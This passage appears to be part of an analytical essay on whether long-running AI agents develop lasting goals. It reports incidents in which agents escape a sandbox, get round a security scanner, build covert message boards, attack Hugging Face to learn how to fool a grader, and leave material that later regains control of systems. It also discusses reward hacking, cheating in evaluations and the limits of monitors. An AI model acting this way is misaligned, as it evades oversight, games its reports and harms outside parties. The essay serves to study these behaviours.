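In the replies to *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Christiano wrote that a system that gets high reward in many different settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that went along with reward throughout training. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence, not with skill at long tasks in particular. Another commenter thought this sounded like a stronger version of Soares's claim. Christiano and Soares would therefore both roughly expect an agent to chase its score, so finding one that does wouldn't settle much between them.

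They differ more clearly about what an agent will do when its assignment changes or ends.

| What the agent wants | If it thinks the task is impossible | In a new run with a different prompt | After scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do the task | It reports this and stops | It takes up the new task | It stops |
| To get a good score | It looks for a way to fake success | It seeks a good score on the new task | It stops |
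| Something lasting | It does whatever serves the lasting aim | It still pursues the old aim | It tries to continue, or to pass the aim on |

The last row would support Soares's warning about targets that nobody chose. The first two rows fit Christiano's view, because the agent's persistence ends with the assignment. But even an agent whose only goal is a good score may resist interruption during an attempt, since it can't get that score if it is switched off.

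### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they run in. This model often kept trying, and sometimes it looked for a way out of the sandbox.

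In one test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's rules said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and submitted the results. Earlier models had given up on that step.

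This is close to the behaviour Soares described, because the model met a barrier and found a way past it. But the aim came from text the model had read. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had a general goal of publishing its work. It followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions and then persisted. If the contest's rules had not mentioned GitHub, the model would presumably have had no reason to leave the sandbox, as Christiano would expect.

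In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked it, and it got around the scanner while openly telling the user what it was doing. This openness is weak evidence against a hidden aim, though an agent could also be bad at hiding one.

OpenAI also designed this model to persist, so the case is weak evidence that persistence appears by itself as agents get better at long tasks. Developers may be training both persistence and skill at long tasks.

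OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the cases they missed minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious breach.

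### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the critic who proposed hourly ratings in his argument with Soares. Many of the agents in the test ran for several days. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack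 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. But they believed that a grader would read the record of each attempt and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI's technical report on the incident instead describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

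Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The grader was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. These numbers are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, classified the transcripts, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail.

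Contrary to the agents' assumption, the grader didn't read their records, so any agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer it already had.

### The task or the score

Many of the agents were working on tasks that no model has ever solved. OpenAI says there are 198 such tasks among the test's 898, and that they made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

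Cohen and Levesque's theory allows an agent to drop a goal once it believes that success is impossible. An agent that wanted only to do its task could then have reported that the task was faulty. Instead, these agents kept looking for a way to appear to have done it, which suggests that the aim that persisted was mostly to pass. They often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Very few considered telling a human, and none did.

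Events during training may explain this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also probed the systems around them more and more often. These findings fit both Christiano's prediction that trained systems will want reward or whatever went along with it and Soares's tangled web of correlates.

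Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain as a pursuit of their own scores. Some arranged to send information about the grader to the message board after their runs had ended. Several risked their own tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents. One agent, which still had a large part of its budget, hesitated to end its run for such an experiment. Other agents urged it on, and it agreed, reasoning that its chance of passing was probably close to zero anyway.

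A shared aim may have replaced the individual ones, but there are more ordinary explanations. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own attempts, so they thought they were giving up very little. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew its own experiment minutes before submitting its work, because it decided the danger to its result was too great.

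### What carried over to later runs

The project did outlast individual runs. One agent whose budget was running out passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then coordinated hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain control of some of OpenAI's systems.

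In these cases, text and files carried the aim or the means from one run to the next, much as a harness passes a plan between sessions. An agent that never read the board had only its own task, so erasing the shared files could have stopped the project, at least in principle.

OpenAI had already done this once. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. On 6 July, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the software the agents were using, which erased the messages. By 8 July, new agents had built another message board. OpenAI says training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication, so the tendency was probably in the model's weights.

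A method persisted across runs, rather than a goal. Each agent first used the board to get help with its assigned task. Bratman's planners adjust their means to serve a lasting goal, whereas these agents kept a favourite method even when a new assignment changed their goal.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its agents broke into systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products instead of the short, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models. This is the episode's best evidence for Christiano, because a fixed desire to break into systems should be harder to suppress.

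The evidence is still incomplete. OpenAI changed the harness as well as the prompt, and it reports how far the rate can fall but not how far the rate usually falls. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, 7 would remain, and hundreds of agents had joined the attack after a single agent made a breakthrough. An agent might also behave better under a stricter prompt because it expects misbehavior to be caught, and the rate alone can't show whether that is the reason or its aim has changed.

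In the trading simulation, some models kept pursuing profit after the goal was switched to emissions. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these models had failed to notice the new instruction or had deliberately ignored it. Nearly every run followed one goal or the other rather than a compromise. But the old transcript was still in the context window. A model that took up the old goal again in an empty context, with no files from its earlier work, would be much stronger evidence of a lasting aim.

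### What nobody could observe

The transcripts can't settle whether the July agents would have stopped once they had passed, because ExploitGym ends a run when the agent submits its work. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs, probably before they could submit anything.

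The investigation had other limits. Its agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

A more direct test would keep some agents running in a closed simulation, with no further task, after they had received a passing score. If they kept collecting passwords and recruiting others, it would be hard to explain their behavior as an attempt to get the score. Researchers could also give the same model an unrelated task in a fresh environment and see whether it put any effort into the old project. Both tests would need many runs, because a lasting aim might appear in only a few.

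### How cheating changes the measured time horizon

To check whether wanting things goes with skill at long tasks, researchers need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on what an agent is willing to do for a good score. METR (2026) had trouble getting such a measure for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. With METR's standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated.

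| How METR counts an attempt with cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about four and a half doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the rate of 3.6 months per doubling used earlier. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving the cheating out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might give the same model a different horizon.

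Soares's correlation is therefore difficult to measure. If cheating counts as success, a model willing to cheat for a higher score looks better at long tasks, and the correlation appears partly because the same actions count as evidence of both skill and unassigned goals. If cheating counts as failure, the model may look less capable than it is, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

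The length of a run also makes such results hard to interpret. OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets for reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Their wants may grow stronger as they work, or they may just have more chances to misbehave. An agent with a 1 per cent chance each hour of trying something forbidden has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a 100-hour run, even if its aims never change.

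METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. So a clean record from the next generation of agents would be ambiguous too.

### Whether to build in lasting goals

An agent that gives up easily is of little use to a founder with a ten-year plan, but it would also be bad at sabotage. Menon and colleagues point out that the risk of deception or manipulation is lower while agents can't hold a goal for long. They add that agents that resist drifting from their goals may also resist correction.

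As the earlier arithmetic showed, even a small cut in an agent's daily chance of quitting can make it far more likely to finish a long project. This is true whether the project is to audit a company's accounts or to prevent anyone from closing the company.

One argument for building in persistence is that an agent that reliably keeps its goal needs fewer reminders and less supervision. Another is that persistence can make the agent safer. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs, and that training the long-running model to retain them kept it within its limits for longer. If the founder's agent retains the instruction to get the accounts in order but loses the one not to contact customers, it may do more damage than an agent that loses both. She needs it to keep to the whole instruction, including the limits and her right to change her mind.

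The case against is that developers may build in the wrong goal. The July agents had persistently pursued a pass, which nobody at OpenAI had wanted for its own sake. A value function like the one Sutton proposes might not have helped, because it would have learned from the same rewards, some of which had gone to cheating. It might then have rated each newly discovered security hole as progress, leading the agent to continue before any score arrived. A goal in the weights is also harder to remove than one written in a file. Bengio's proposal avoids the problem by leaving out persistent goals, but then a person or another program has to keep the work going.

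OpenAI keeps its agents persistent and monitors them. If a monitor checked an agent once a day, and each check had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a harmful project, even an agent that never gave up would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of going unnoticed for 100 days. But an agent that learns what the monitor misses can evade it day after day, so the checks would no longer be independent. OpenAI has already seen its long-running model work around a scanner.

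Developers could also limit how long an agent stays committed to a goal. Singh proposed that an agent decide in advance how much effort a goal is worth, and the agent could stop and report to a person once it has spent that effort. Some of the July agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow, and many had impossible tasks. If they had been required to report after a few hours without progress, OpenAI might have learned that the tasks were faulty before the attack on Hugging Face.

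The founder could use the same rule and renew her agent's assignment every three months. Over ten years, she would have 39 chances to correct or cancel it. She could also use any of those chances to abandon the company after a bad quarter, so she would have to supply some of the steadiness that she didn't build into the agent.
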